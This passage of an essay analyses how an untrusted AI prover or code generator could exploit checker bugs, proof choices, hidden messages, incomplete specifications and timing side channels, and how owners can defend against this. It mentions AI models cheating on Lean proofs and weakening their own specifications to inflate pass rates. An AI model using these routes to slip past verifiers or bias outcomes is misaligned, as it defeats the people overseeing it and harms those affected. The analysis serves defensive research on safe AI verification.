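An obvious response is to run every proof through several checkers written by different people. Besides Lean's own kernel, Lean lists nanoda and nanobruijn, both written in the programming language Rust, and lean4lean, written in Lean. When two checkers disagree about a proof, at least one has a bug. Lean Kernel Arena tests checkers on valid and invalid proofs and ranks highest those that accept the fewest invalid proofs. Comparator can now run nanoda alongside Lean's kernel.

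This has already worked in some cases. An OpenAI agent built two exploits from one of the August bugs, and nanoda caught both.

But Kumar's file, which exploited separate bugs in Lean's kernel and in nanoda, passed a week-old version of nanoda. Nanoda's developers had just fixed their bug, so the current version would have rejected the file. According to the postmortem, Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

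Lean4lean also missed the Collatz bug, because its code for that part of the logic was ported from the official kernel, including the flaw. With another of the August bugs, it was nanoda that accepted the bogus proof along with Lean's kernel, while the developers believe lean4lean doesn't have the flaw.

It's tempting to multiply probabilities here. If each of two independent checkers misses one honest mistake in a thousand, both together miss one in a million. A hostile prover doesn't make mistakes at random, though. Let $B_1$ and $B_2$ be the sets of bogus files that each checker accepts. The prover needs only one file in

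$$B_1 \cap B_2.$$

This set can contain something even when the checkers' bugs are unrelated, as the Collatz file showed. A second checker still makes the search harder, because the prover has to find two flaws and a way to combine them.

*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a $256 bet between Max and Thomas, who wrote it. Max wins if, within a year, an AI-generated Lean proof passes comparator and at least two experienced Lean programmers discuss it, but its flaw takes at least 48 hours to come to light. Max argues that training on Lean will produce models that cheat and that some of the cheating will get past a cursory expert review. Thomas also expects more soundness bugs and more cheating, but he is betting that exploits are brittle and that experts with good tools will spot them quickly. For example, writing out the faulty definition from the Collatz file as ordinary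 source code causes an immediate error.

Thomas's defence weakens the original argument, because experts who inspect a suspicious proof are no longer using only the verdict. He partly avoids this by having programs probe the exported file, which can't attack them by executing code. If a person reads the proof to look for cheating, a hostile prover can try to influence them through what it wrote.

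### Reading and reusing a proof

In practice, provers can choose between different proofs of the same statement. Stérin (2026), in *Opus 4.6 is great at formal proofs (Rocq/Lean4)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 proved 258 of the 260 lemmas in an existing Rocq proof about BB(4), which concerns how long certain very simple machines can run before stopping. About 70% of its proofs were shorter than the originals. These differences matter to someone who reads the proofs, but not to someone who only needs to know that the lemmas hold.

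The most worrying difference is a message to the reader, such as the threat Christiano imagined. Comments and invented names are the easiest places to put one, and the owner can automatically strip the comments and replace the names. The order of the steps and the choice of method can still carry information, but a threat in fluent English would be much harder to convey through them.

An owner who never reads the proof avoids the problem, but may lose much of what a mathematician wants from it. *Mathematical Proof Between Generations* (Bayer, Benzmüller and colleagues, 2022) contrasts how theory defines a proof with how mathematicians use one. In theory, a proof establishes that a statement is true. Mathematicians also read proofs to learn why it is true and to pick up methods for other problems.

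An expert may not accept a proof on the checker's verdict alone. In 2026 OpenAI announced a result on the Partition Principle, a question in set theory, and ChatGPT had generated a Lean proof of it. The set theorist Asaf Karagila, who is well known for caring about this question, writes in *Blog posts from 2026* that he has not read the Lean proof, does not intend to, and will not accept it (Karagila, 2026).

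Even without hiding a message in a proof, a hostile prover can harm the people who read it. It could choose a long case-by-case check over a short argument that would have revealed a general method. Every step would be correct, but readers would learn less. The size of this selection harm depends on the baseline $q$, because an indifferent prover might have found the long proof too.

The choice also matters to people who keep a proof and build on it. Lean Refactor Arena's *Contributing* calls for long Lean proofs, ideally slow to compile, to test how well AI systems shorten them without changing the theorem. The arena's existing proofs run from 55 to 209 lines. A prover that always chose slow proofs could make a large library slow to rebuild, even though every theorem in it was true.

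Developers may also train new provers on old proofs. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* notes that neural provers learn mostly from proof steps taken from proof assistants. An untrusted prover whose work enters a public library could therefore influence how later provers write proofs. It is unclear how much harm this could cause.

Reuse can also undo the owner's control over the statement. Suppose a prover introduces its own definition of "secure" within a proof for convenience. The definition does no harm there, because the theorem's statement doesn't use it. But if a colleague later takes the definition from the library to state a new theorem, the untrusted prover has helped decide what that theorem means.

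## Proofs that contain a computation

People also keep some proofs in order to run them. Suppose someone proves that for every whole number $n$ there is a prime greater than $n$. If the proof shows how to find such a prime, it is also a program that takes $n$ and returns a prime greater than $n$. Different valid proofs can give programs that return different primes, so whoever picks the proof also picks which prime is returned.

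### Reading a proof as a function

Logicians call the match between proofs and programs the *Curry–Howard correspondence*. Lean relies on it when it treats a proof of "$p$ implies $q$" as a function. For the question of choice, the correspondence matters most when a theorem claims that something exists. A *constructive* proof of such a claim supplies a witness and a proof that the witness has the stated property. A constructive proof that for every $n$ there is an $m$ with some property therefore gives a function from each $n$ to a suitable $m$.

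A constructive proof of "$A$ or $B$" establishes one of the two and records which, so a program that receives the proof can use that information. This makes some obvious-sounding claims impossible to prove constructively, such as "every program either stops or runs forever". A constructive proof of that claim would be a method for telling which of these a given program does, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this for all programs.

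According to Theorem Proving in Lean 4, for most of history mathematicians could generally extract an algorithm from a proof of "for every $x$ there is a $y$". In the nineteenth century they turned to more abstract arguments that omit algorithmic detail, and they came to accept theorems that are false if read as claims about what a program can compute.

### From proof to program

*Program extraction* automatically turns a formal proof into a program. Wiesnet's *Verified Program Extraction in Number Theory* (2025) uses Minlog, a proof assistant designed for this. Users mark which parts of a statement carry data. Minlog has two versions of "there is", one that keeps the witness and one that discards it, and likewise two versions of "or". Equations carry no data.

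Minlog extracts a program from a proof in three steps. It first works out from the statement alone what kind of output a proof must deliver and what would make that output correct. For the theorem about primes, the output is a function $f$ from numbers to numbers, and it is correct if $f(n)$ is always a prime greater than $n$. Minlog then keeps the steps of the proof that build data and drops those that only justify them. Finally, it constructs a proof that the resulting program is correct. A user can export the program to the programming language Haskell and run it.

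Euclid's proof of the theorem shows how much the second step removes. Multiply the numbers from 1 to $n$ to get $n!$, add 1, and take any prime factor $p$ of the result. If $p$ were at most $n$, it would divide both $n!$ and $n!+1$, so it would divide their difference, which is 1. No prime divides 1, so $p$ is greater than $n$. The documentation of Isabelle, another proof assistant, includes a program extracted from this proof. Its main line just computes a prime factor of $n!+1$. The program omits the argument about dividing 1 because that argument only explains why the answer is right.

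Because of the correctness proof from the third step, the program can't return 9 or a prime that is too small. But an untrusted prover can still choose among the primes that are large enough.

### Two proofs that there is a larger prime

Another proof tries $n+1$, $n+2$ and so on until it reaches a prime. It uses Euclid's argument only to show that the search will end, at $n!+1$ at the latest. For $n = 5$, Euclid's method gives

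$$5! + 1 = 121 = 11 \times 11,$$

so the program returns 11. The search tries 6, then 7, and returns 7. Both programs come from valid proofs of the same theorem.

The instruction "take a prime factor" also leaves a choice when a number has several. Isabelle's program takes the first factor its factoring routine lists, which may not be the smallest. For 1007, the routine lists 53 before 19. The table compares this program with the upward search and with a version of Euclid's proof that takes the smallest factor. The values for Isabelle's program come from applying its rule by hand.

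| $n$ | $n!+1$ | Isabelle's program | Smallest factor | Upward search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| 5 | 11 × 11 | 11 | 11 | 7 |
| 6 | 7 × 103 | 103 | 7 | 7 |
| 8 | 61 × 661 | 661 | 61 | 11 |
| 10 | 11 × 329,891 | 329,891 | 11 | 11 |

Small details of a proof can matter as much as its main idea. Hillel Furstenberg used topology, the study of continuity and shape, to prove that there are infinitely many primes. In *Fast Cut-Elimination using Proof Terms* (2018), Gabriel Ebner describes running a formal version of this proof through a procedure that extracts a new prime. He expected the same kind of answer as Euclid's proof gives. He also notes that substituting a slightly different value at one point in the proof can change an answer from 2 to 3.

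Whether the choice of prime matters depends on what the prime is for. Some programs store data in a table with a prime number of slots. If a program needs more than 10 slots, 11 will do, and a table with 329,891 would take up about 30,000 times as much memory. A hostile prover could also write a proof that carries out any computation that is sure to stop and uses the result to decide how many primes to skip. By choosing among the first $2^{20}$ primes above $n$, the prover could send a 20-bit message, and a different one for each $n$.

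### Asking for the least prime

The owner can remove this freedom by asking for the *least* prime greater than $n$. Only one number meets that description for each $n$, so every valid proof yields a program with the same answers.

The owner can also get the least answer from a proof that doesn't supply it. Wiesnet proves a lemma for properties that a program can test, such as being prime. If someone proves that a number below some bound has the property, in the form that discards the witness, the extracted program tests 0, 1, 2 and so on, and returns the first number that passes. The prover's witness is used only to show that the search will succeed, and extraction drops that argument.

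This resembles Christiano's plan to extract the first proof in dictionary order from his genies, which failed because the genies could withhold earlier proofs. Here the owner's program tests every candidate, so the prover can't withhold any. This only works if the search is feasible. If the smallest number with the property has a hundred digits, no computer will reach it by counting, and the owner may have to accept a witness from the prover.

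Even when the answer is unique, a hostile prover can choose a slow way to compute it. Berghofer's *Theory Pigeonhole* gives two Isabelle proofs of the *pigeonhole principle*. If $n+2$ pigeons each go into one of $n+1$ holes, two must share a hole. The program extracted from each proof takes a list of each pigeon's hole and returns two pigeons that share one.

Both programs start by comparing the last pigeon with all the earlier ones. If there is no match, the faster program does the same with the next-to-last pigeon, and so on. Its number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the number of pigeons.

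The slower program comes from a proof that reduces the problem to one with fewer holes. Once the last pigeon turns out to be alone, the proof sets it aside and moves any pigeons in the highest-numbered hole into the hole it has vacated. The remaining pigeons then use one hole fewer, and the argument starts again. However, the program doesn't store the new arrangement. Each time it needs a pigeon's position, it works it out from the previous arrangement, which takes two lookups. After 20 rounds, one lookup requires

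$$2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$$

lookups in the original list.

Moving the pigeons never separates two that share a hole or puts together two that don't, so the programs return the same pair for every valid list. The slower proof isn't obviously suspicious, and Isabelle's documentation calls it "quite elegant from a mathematical point of view". A mathematician choosing between the proofs for elegance could easily pick the one that produces the exponential program.

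The way a proof represents numbers can also affect the speed of its computation. Wiesnet compares proofs that build each number by adding 1 repeatedly with proofs that use binary digits. Building one million takes a million steps in the first form but only 20 digits in the second. The first kind of proof is generally simpler, and he switches between the two, partly to get efficient programs. If the statement being proved specifies only the correct answer, a proof can use either form.

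### One theorem, many bounds

The logician Georg Kreisel thought the validity of a theorem was "only a small part of the significant knowledge contained in the proof". From the early 1950s he looked for ways to extract the rest, a process he called *unwinding* a proof. Kohlenbach (2022), in *Kreisel's 'shift of emphasis' and contemporary proof mining*, describes how he and others developed this into a systematic program called *proof mining*.

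Proof mining often produces a *bound*, a number guaranteed to be large enough for some purpose. Roth's theorem, for example, implies that certain irrational numbers have only finitely many unusually good approximations by fractions. Kreisel suggested using a proof of the theorem to bound how many there are, and Horst Luckhardt later did this and obtained the first polynomial bounds.

The original proof doesn't have to be constructive. According to Kohlenbach, analysts can extract a function from an ordinary classical proof of "for every $n$ there is an $m$" if the condition on $m$ is simple enough to test. In a problem about approximating functions by polynomials, he even obtained better bounds from standard non-constructive proofs than others had from a fully constructive treatment.

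Much of a proof still makes no difference to the bound. Kreisel advised anyone unwinding a proof to suppress the parts that only establish facts of the form "this holds for all numbers", because their details don't affect the result. An untrusted prover's choice between two valid proofs of such a fact would not matter to someone who wants only the bound.

The rest of the proof limits how good the bound can be. Kohlenbach gives the example of a method that improves an approximate solution step by step. Proof mining gave a bound of order $2^{1/\varepsilon}$ on the number of steps before a further step changes the answer by less than $\varepsilon$. A much smaller, polynomial bound might also hold, but he thinks finding one would probably take an essentially new proof.

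Different proofs of the same theorem can give very different bounds, as they do for van der Waerden's theorem. The theorem guarantees that if $N$ is large enough, every coloring of the numbers from 1 to $N$ with $r$ colors contains $k$ evenly spaced numbers of the same color. The smallest $N$ that works is the *van der Waerden number* $W(r,k)$. For two colors and three evenly spaced numbers, it is 9. The numbers up to 8 avoid the pattern if 1, 2, 5 and 6 are red and 3, 4, 7 and 8 are blue. Adding 9 to this coloring completes either 1, 5, 9 in red or 7, 8, 9 in blue.

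Van der Waerden's method gives a bound of 325 for this case. Split the numbers from 1 to 325 into 65 blocks of five. There are $2^5 = 32$ ways to color a block, so two of the first 33 blocks have the same coloring. If these are blocks $B$ and $B+D$, then block $B+2D$ is also among the 65.

Two of the first three numbers in block $B$ must share a color. Suppose they are red and are at positions $a$ and $a+e$. Position $a+2e$ is still inside the block. If it is red, block $B$ already contains three evenly spaced red numbers. If it is blue, there are two cases for the number at position $a+2e$ in block $B+2D$. If that number is blue, it completes a blue sequence with the numbers at the same position in blocks $B$ and $B+D$. If it is red, it completes a red sequence with position $a$ in block $B$ and position $a+e$ in block $B+D$.

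The method treats each coloring of a block as a single color, so 2 colors become 32. With three colors, it has to build blocks out of blocks, and eventually treats every coloring of 30,625 consecutive numbers as a separate color. The resulting bound on $W(3,3)$ has 14,617 digits, although the true value is 27.

This method in general gives bounds of Ackermann type, according to *A quantitative ergodic theory proof of Szemerédi's theorem*. Such bounds grow faster than any *primitive recursive* function, meaning any function computable using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. Saharon Shelah found the first proof with a primitive recursive bound. According to *The ergodic and combinatorial approaches to Szemerédi's theorem*, he improved the bound by avoiding steps that massively increase the number of colors.

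Timothy Gowers approached the problem from the opposite direction. Szemerédi's theorem is a stronger result, which says that any sufficiently dense set of numbers contains the evenly spaced pattern. Earlier arguments used van der Waerden's theorem to prove results like it. Gowers proved Szemerédi's theorem first and then derived

$$W(r,k) \le 2^{2^{r^{2^{2^{k+9}}}}}.$$

Bergelson and Richter (2026) report in *Van der Waerden's theorem on arithmetic progressions* that this was the best known general bound for a long time. Leng, Sah and Sawhney (2024) later improved it in *Improved Bounds for Szemerédi's Theorem*, again by way of Szemerédi's theorem.

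The ranking can reverse in particular cases. For two colors and three numbers, Gowers's formula gives

$$2^{2^{2^{2^{4096}}}},$$

which is vastly larger than the 325 from the oldest method. A program that had to check every coloring up to the bound would be hopeless with either number, though it would be easy with 9. *Exact Values and Bounds for Four Color Quadratic Polynomial van der Waerden* (2026) lists only seven nontrivial van der Waerden numbers whose exact values are known, so in most cases people who want a number have to rely on a bound from some proof.

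Shelah and Gowers obtained their bounds by finding new proofs. The logician Jean-Yves Girard instead analyzed an existing proof by Furstenberg and Benjamin Weiss. *Perspectives for proof unwinding by programming languages techniques* (2016) reports that he got essentially the same bound as they had. Mining a proof also involves choices, because ordinary proofs are not written in a formal system. *Proof Theory* (2017) points out that the analyst has to decide how to model them.

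A lower bound on $W(r,k)$ needs a different kind of witness, a coloring that avoids the pattern. *A new lower bound for two-color van der Waerden numbers* (Campos, Fox and Schildkraut, August 2026) proved that $W(2,k)$ is at least about $k\,2^{k-1}$ for large $k$, confirming a conjecture of Erdős. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro had found the coloring and generated a proof. The mathematicians kept the coloring but replaced the proof, much as program extraction keeps the data in a formal proof but not the justification. Their own proof mainly adapts one from the 1960s and draws somewhat on the model's. Any other coloring that avoids the pattern over the same range of numbers would have supported the same bound.

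### Two ways for a type to equal itself

In Lean, a proof that two types are equal lets a program convert a value of one into a value of the other, and the choice of proof can't affect the result. In homotopy type theory, the choice can affect the result. For example, a type with two elements, "on" and "off", can be matched one-to-one with itself in two ways, either by pairing each element with itself or by pairing each with the other.

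Univalence turns each matching into a proof that the type equals itself. Carrying "on" along the first proof gives "on", and carrying it along the second gives "off". If the two proofs were equal, they would give the same result, so

$$\text{on} = \text{off}.$$

The theory therefore has to keep them distinct. A prover who may supply any proof that the type equals itself can decide whether a safety switch ends up on or off.

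The number of choices grows quickly with the size of the type. A type with $n$ elements has $n!$ one-to-one matchings with itself, so there are $n!$ different proofs that it equals itself. For a type with 52 elements, such as the cards in a deck, the prover has about 226 bits of choice.

In homotopy type theory, a proof that two types are equal includes a particular way of converting between them, and that conversion is data that a program can use. The theory also has an operation called *propositional truncation*, which turns any type into a mere proposition. Truncating the equality leaves only the fact that some conversion exists. A program can no longer use it to convert the value "on" to a particular result, so the prover's choice of conversion stops mattering.

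### Evidence or program

These examples could count as exceptions to the claim that the choice of proof is harmless. Alternatively, the claim can be read as applying only to proofs used as evidence, and in these examples someone is using the proof as a program.

The two proofs about primes favor the second view. If the owner records only that there is a prime above every $n$, the entry is the same whichever proof arrives. If the owner runs the proofs on 5, one returns 11 and the other returns 7. The proofs are the same in both cases, so whether the choice between them matters depends on how the owner uses them.

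However, the choice can matter even if nobody runs the function. Suppose a library keeps the function $f$ that a proof provides, and someone later proves the theorem $f(5) = 11$. If the prover had supplied the upward search instead, that theorem would be false. So "used as a program" has to cover any later definition or theorem that depends on the witness.

The form of the original claim decides whether such later work is possible. Lean can express the claim about primes in two ways:

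$$\exists\, m,\ m \text{ is prime and } m > n$$

$$\{\, m \;//\; m \text{ is prime and } m > n \,\}$$

The first is a proposition, so later definitions can depend on the fact that a suitable $m$ exists, but not on which one the prover used. The second is a type of data, and it keeps the witness. If a function returns an element of this type for every $n$, everything built on the function inherits the prover's choice of $m$. An owner who only wants to know that larger primes exist should therefore ask for the first. One who wants an actual prime from the prover needs the second, and should treat the prover as the author of a program.

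A proof can keep data without giving the prover a choice about it. Theorem Proving in Lean 4 contrasts the ordinary proposition "$p$ or not $p$" with a type called Decidable, which records which of the two is true so that a program can branch on it. Since $p$ and "not $p$" can't both be true, a sound checker will accept only one answer. The prover can still choose how long the program takes to find it.

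The proof file still contains the witness even when the logic discards it. If a prover uses $n!+1$ to show that a prime larger than $n$ exists, anyone who opens the file can see this and write a program that finds such a prime the same way. Proof mining depends on being able to read the proof like this, since analysts often extract bounds from proofs of theorems that don't mention any.

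## Programs: answers the specification allows but nobody wanted

An owner who asks for a program usually wants to run it, so its answers matter directly. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) proposes a way to use AI systems that are too powerful to deploy. A person writes the specification, and an AI writes the program along with a proof that the program meets it. A small trusted checker (about 300 lines of Python, according to Tegmark) then verifies the proof. The person doesn't have to read the program or the proof, so a lot depends on the specification.

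A program's specification usually has two parts. The *precondition* limits the inputs that the program has to handle, and the *postcondition* states how the output must relate to the input. To verify a program $f$ is to prove that for every input $x$,

$$\text{Pre}(x) \Rightarrow \text{Post}(x, f(x)).$$

A proof that a program meets its specification covers every permitted input, unlike a set of tests, but it guarantees only what the postcondition requires. In *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026) call a postcondition *complete* if it rejects every output its author didn't intend, so an incomplete one accepts at least one answer nobody wanted. A complete postcondition may still accept several answers if its author would be happy with any of them.

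### Sorting a list

Suppose the owner wants a program that sorts a list, but the postcondition requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list passes, because an empty list has no items out of order. The owner can fix this by also requiring the output to be a rearrangement of the input. For a list of plain numbers, only one output then meets the specification.

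Records with other information attached are harder. Suppose an employer sorts 100 job applicants by score, from 10 down to 1, and ten applicants have each score. The ten applicants in each group can appear in $10!$ orders, so the number of correct outputs is

$$(10!)^{10} \approx 2^{218}.$$

The program therefore has about 218 bits of choice on this one input. If it could read a 128-bit encryption key, it could encode the whole key in the order of the tied applicants.

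The choice can also affect the applicants. If the employer interviews everyone who scored at least 6, the order within each group makes no difference to who gets an interview. But if the employer interviews the first 15 people on the list, all ten applicants with the top score get interviews, and the program decides which five of the next ten join them. It can do this in 252 ways, which is just under 8 bits of choice. The other 210 bits don't affect who gets an interview. A hostile program can use those 8 bits to shut out someone who would have had an even chance if ties were broken at random.

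The owner can remove all 218 bits by requiring a *stable* sort, which keeps tied records in the order they arrived. Only one output is then correct. However, the input order now determines who gets the interviews. If the same untrusted AI also compiled the list of applicants, it can make the same choice by ordering that list.

### Searching for a second answer

Feng and colleagues built LeetProof, an AI system that turns a task in plain English into a specification, a program and a Lean proof. Before it writes any program, LeetProof tests the specification on inputs paired with their intended outputs. For each pair, it checks that the precondition accepts the input and that the postcondition accepts the intended output. It then searches for a different output that the postcondition also accepts.

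One of their examples is a program that decides whether a list is a *rotated* sorted list, meaning a sorted list with some items moved from the front to the back. The list 1, 2, 3 qualifies, with no items moved, so the program should return true. An early version of the postcondition was

$$\text{result} = \text{true} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the list is a rotated sorted list}.$$

LeetProof found that false also passes for this input. The postcondition restricts the program only when it returns true, so a program that always returns false meets the specification for every list. Replacing "implies" with "if and only if" fixes this by requiring the program to return true whenever the list qualifies.

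When the answer is true or false, LeetProof has only one alternative to try. For other tasks, it tries random outputs and small changes to the intended output, such as adding a little to a number, swapping the two halves of a pair, or deleting an item from a list.

The researchers ran the same checks on VERINA and CLEVER, two published collections of programming tasks with reference specifications in Lean. In one day on a laptop, they found 13 problems in VERINA and 18 in CLEVER. They found three more in VERINA by comparing its specifications with ones that LeetProof had written. Aristotle, the prover that solved the easier Erdős problem, tried to prove each pair equivalent, and the researchers inspected the pairs where it failed.

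That makes 34 problems in 350 tasks, or roughly 10%. Of these, 28 were incomplete postconditions. One was a bug in a reference program, so the share of defective specifications is slightly lower. The benchmarks' developers acknowledged 33 of the 34 problems and were still reviewing the other.

In *VeriContest*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) found similar gaps in their own benchmark of 1,006 competitive-programming problems. An AI agent drafted most of the specifications, and human experts reviewed them. The researchers turned 854 of the postconditions into programs that could test an output, and ran them on wrong answers produced by breaking the correct program or altering its outputs. Sixty postconditions accepted at least one wrong answer.

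One of the sixty postconditions was for a program that finds the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or returns −1 twice if the number is absent. The postcondition accepted −9 and −8 as positions. A manual review of the remaining 152 postconditions found 13 more that were incomplete.

Another corrected specification had the same mistake as the one for the rotated list. The task was to find how many burgers of two sizes would use up a supply of tomato and cheese slices. A one-way implication let the program return an empty answer even when a solution existed. The two reviewers initially disagreed about this specification, so the gap wasn't obvious even to people looking for one.

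AI-written specifications can also fail by replacing a condition with a weaker one that looks similar. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) describes a model that was supposed to require two numbers to have no common factor greater than 1. Its specification required only that at least one be odd, so it accepted 3 and 6.

### Why the verifier doesn't notice

A verifier checks a program against its specification, and an incomplete specification makes this check easier to pass. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, explain this with two sets. Let $P$ contain every pair of an input and the output that the program gives for it, and let $S$ contain every pair that the specification accepts. Verification establishes that

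$$P \subseteq S,$$

but it doesn't limit how much larger $S$ can be. The postcondition "true" accepts every output, so every program meets it.

Their main example is a program that returns the largest number in a list. The postcondition requires the result to be at least as large as every number in the list, but doesn't require it to be in the list. For the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, the correct program returns 5, but the verifier would also be right to accept a program that returns 100.

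*Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens when AI models and older tools write specifications for existing Java programs. Of 14,936 specifications that passed the verifier, 22.7% had no postcondition. In more than half of those cases, the output was just the original program with no specification.

The researchers also tested the specifications on correct and altered outputs. Only 35.6% accepted at least three quarters of the correct outputs and rejected at least three quarters of the altered ones. One weak specification, for a program that swaps the case of a letter, required only that a lowercase input produce a capital letter, so a program that turned "a" into "Q" would have satisfied it.

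A specification can also allow wrong answers because its precondition is too strict. An older tool called Houdini had the highest pass rate in the study, but in about 91% of its verified specifications that had a postcondition, the precondition excluded every valid input, so the program could meet the specification without giving a correct answer on any of them.

A weak specification does no harm to a correct program that already exists, but it becomes dangerous if someone asks an untrusted AI to replace that program with a faster one that meets the same specification. The old program returned the right answers because its author intended it to, and the specification doesn't require the new one to do so.

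Zhang and Zhai (2026), in *POSTCONDBENCH*, found a similar weakness in AI-written postconditions for 420 functions from real software projects. In a single attempt, GPT-5 wrote postconditions that held for the correct program 48% of the time, but only 26% of its attempts also ruled out every deliberately broken version the researchers tried. They examined 50 cases in which a postcondition from GPT-5 or Claude 4.5 failed to rule out a broken version. In 78% of these, the postcondition constrained the function's return value too weakly. In another 16%, it left out a change to stored data.

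Other verified programs can expose some of these gaps. Huang and colleagues explain that when one program calls another, the verifier relies on the called program's specification and ignores its code. If the calling program needs the largest number to be in the list, its proof will fail because the specification doesn't guarantee this, and its author will have a reason to investigate. This check is missing when the answer goes to a person or to unverified software, because nothing has to be proved about how they use it.

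### Reading the success rates

Incomplete specifications also make it hard to interpret reports of how well AI writes verified programs. In November 2025, Tegmark reported success rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean for tasks where people supplied the specification and AI did the rest.

Xie and colleagues got much lower figures in 2026 on their competitive-programming problems in Rust. GPT-5.5, the best of the ten models they tested, wrote a correct program for 97.5% of the problems and a correct specification for 57.2%. When the researchers gave it a correct program and specification, it proved in 13.8% of cases that the program met the specification. It produced the program, specification and proof from a plain description only 6.8% of the time.

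Those figures are for a single attempt. On a sample of 200 problems, GPT-5.5's proof success rate rose to 48.5% when it could revise a failed proof up to ten times using the verifier's error messages. Feng and colleagues also found that extra effort helped. With a budget of $5 per problem, LeetProof fully verified programs for 28 of 50 problems. Aristotle then completed the proofs for another 18, and LeetProof failed to write an acceptable program for the remaining four.

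A benchmark's success rate counts every program that meets its specification, even if the specification is weak. An AI that writes its own specifications can raise its rate by making them weaker. Misu and colleagues gave coding agents feedback on how many wrong answers their specifications accepted. With this feedback, the share of tasks on one benchmark for which Claude Code wrote an adequate specification rose from 52% to 62%. But the share that passed the verifier fell from 86% to 74%, because stronger postconditions are harder to prove. A developer who selected agents by pass rate alone would have preferred the ones with weaker specifications.

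### When many answers are right

LeetProof's search for a second answer assumes there is only one right answer. This suits many programming exercises, and Feng and colleagues chose most of their 50 problems partly because each had a single answer. But the assumption can distort a task. For two problems in VERINA, LeetProof added requirements that were not in the original problem, such as a rule for breaking ties.

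For schedules, by contrast, finding a second valid answer doesn't reveal a mistake in the specification. Suppose a hospital has twelve doctors and twelve holiday shifts, one of which is on Christmas Day, and each doctor must work one shift. There are $12!$ valid schedules, or about 479 million, which gives the program almost 29 bits of choice. The hospital would accept any of them, so a specification that allows them all is complete.

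The program can still use its choice against someone. Suppose it always gives Christmas Day to Dr. Lee. Score the harm to her as 1 if she works that day and 0 if she doesn't. A random schedule has an expected harm of $1/12$, so the selection harm to her is

$$1 - \frac{1}{12} = \frac{11}{12}.$$

Whether the choice looks harmful depends on whose interests the hospital counts. If it counts only the total number of doctors who work on Christmas Day, the selection harm is zero, because every schedule assigns exactly one.

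One schedule wouldn't reveal the bias, since somebody has to work on Christmas Day. Ten in a row that assign it to Dr. Lee would, because the chance of that happening at random is about one in 62 billion. The hospital could prevent the worst outcome by giving the program past schedules and requiring it to assign Christmas Day to a doctor who has worked it least often. In the first year, though, all twelve doctors would be tied, so the program could still choose any of them.

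A delivery company can likewise ask for the shortest route, but several may be equally short, and a program could always pick the one that passes a particular shop. If the company accepts any route within 5% of the shortest, the program has even more room to favor the shop.

The owner could force a single answer by asking for the first valid schedule in alphabetical order, just as one can ask for the least prime. But this rule might favor the same doctors every year, and for more complicated schedules, finding the first one could take too long.

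Another option is to hide who would benefit. The hospital could replace the doctors' names with randomly assigned numbers before running the program and restore the names afterwards. The program could still give Christmas Day to number 7, but each doctor would be equally likely to be number 7. This wouldn't work if other details identified the doctors, for example if only Dr. Lee had asked for Wednesdays off.

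### How far better specifications help

For tasks with one right answer, a better specification can solve the problem completely. The owner can often define the answer with a simple program that is too slow for everyday use, and require the AI's program to return the same result. In Feng and colleagues' prime number example, the specification defines a prime by counting all its divisors, while the verified program tries possible divisors only up to the square root. An untrusted AI could use another method, and its program might behave differently in other ways, but it would have to return the same answer.

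If the owner has no such definition, they can try to prove that the specification allows only one answer:

$$\text{Pre}(x) \land \text{Post}(x,y) \land \text{Post}(x,y') \;\Rightarrow\; y = y'.$$

*SpecAgent* (2026) uses a verifier to check whether a specification allows only one return value for each permitted input. But Feng and colleagues note that similar proofs attempted by another system were often too hard for its automatic prover.

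Failing to prove that a specification allows only one answer doesn't show that it allows a second. Silva and colleagues describe an earlier tool that could prove a specification strong but couldn't prove one weak. Their own evidence of weakness is a pair of verified programs that return different outputs for the same input. An owner with neither a proof of strength nor such a pair has to rely on tests.

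Tests are good at catching accidental gaps in a specification but poor at stopping a generator that looks for them. Suppose a postcondition is complete except that it accepts any output for lists of exactly 4,096 items. Random tests on short lists would never reveal this. An untrusted AI could read the postcondition, find the exception and write a program that gives the right answer for every length except 4,096.

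Altering correct outputs can also miss gaps in a specification. Suppose a program should return the day of the week for a given date, but the postcondition requires only that it return one of the seven names. Changing a letter in "Tuesday" produces a word that the postcondition rejects, so the specification appears complete. Finding the gap would require substituting another day, such as "Friday". Misu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for postconditions that only list every possible result.

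Automatic tests also cover a smaller share of the complicated postconditions, which most need testing. Xie and colleagues' tool couldn't convert 15% of the postconditions into programs. Among problems from the website LeetCode, it failed on 5.3% of the postconditions for easy problems and 18.0% of those for hard problems, which tend to be more complicated.

Proving that a specification allows only one answer doesn't show that the answer is right. For example, a postcondition that requires every answer to be 0 easily passes a uniqueness check. Three of LeetProof's specifications for VERINA were wrong because they were too strict in unusual cases, and its tests missed the errors because no test case violated the extra restrictions. Such specifications don't give a hostile generator more freedom, but they still lead to the wrong program.

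Experts make mistakes in specifications too. Silva and colleagues cite a study by Fonseca and colleagues that found faults in the specifications of three formally verified distributed systems, which are programs that run across several computers.

AI can help find and fix these mistakes. When the coding agent Codex received feedback from Misu and colleagues' tests, it wrote adequate specifications for 75% of tasks on one benchmark, up from 60%, and for 41% on another, up from 25%. The researchers scored the specifications with separate tests that the agents never saw, so an agent couldn't do well just by fitting its specification to the feedback. But if the same untrusted AI writes both the specification and the program, it can leave a gap in the specification that affects so few inputs that hidden tests are unlikely to find it, then exploit it in the program.

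## Programs: behaviour the specification does not mention

A specification that allows exactly one answer for every input still leaves open how the program computes it. An *observable* is anything about a running program that something else can detect or be affected by. Most postconditions mention only one observable, the return value.

A specification for a password checker might say that the program receives a guess of up to 64 letters and returns true if the guess matches a stored password, and false otherwise. This fixes the return value, but an untrusted generator that writes the program can still choose much else about it.

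The generator can choose how long a password checker takes to run. A natural method compares the letters one by one and stops at the first mismatch. The program then takes slightly longer when the first letter is right, so anyone who can time it precisely can find the password letter by letter. For a password of eight lowercase letters, this takes at most $26 \times 8 = 208$ guesses, rather than up to $26^8$, or about 209 billion.

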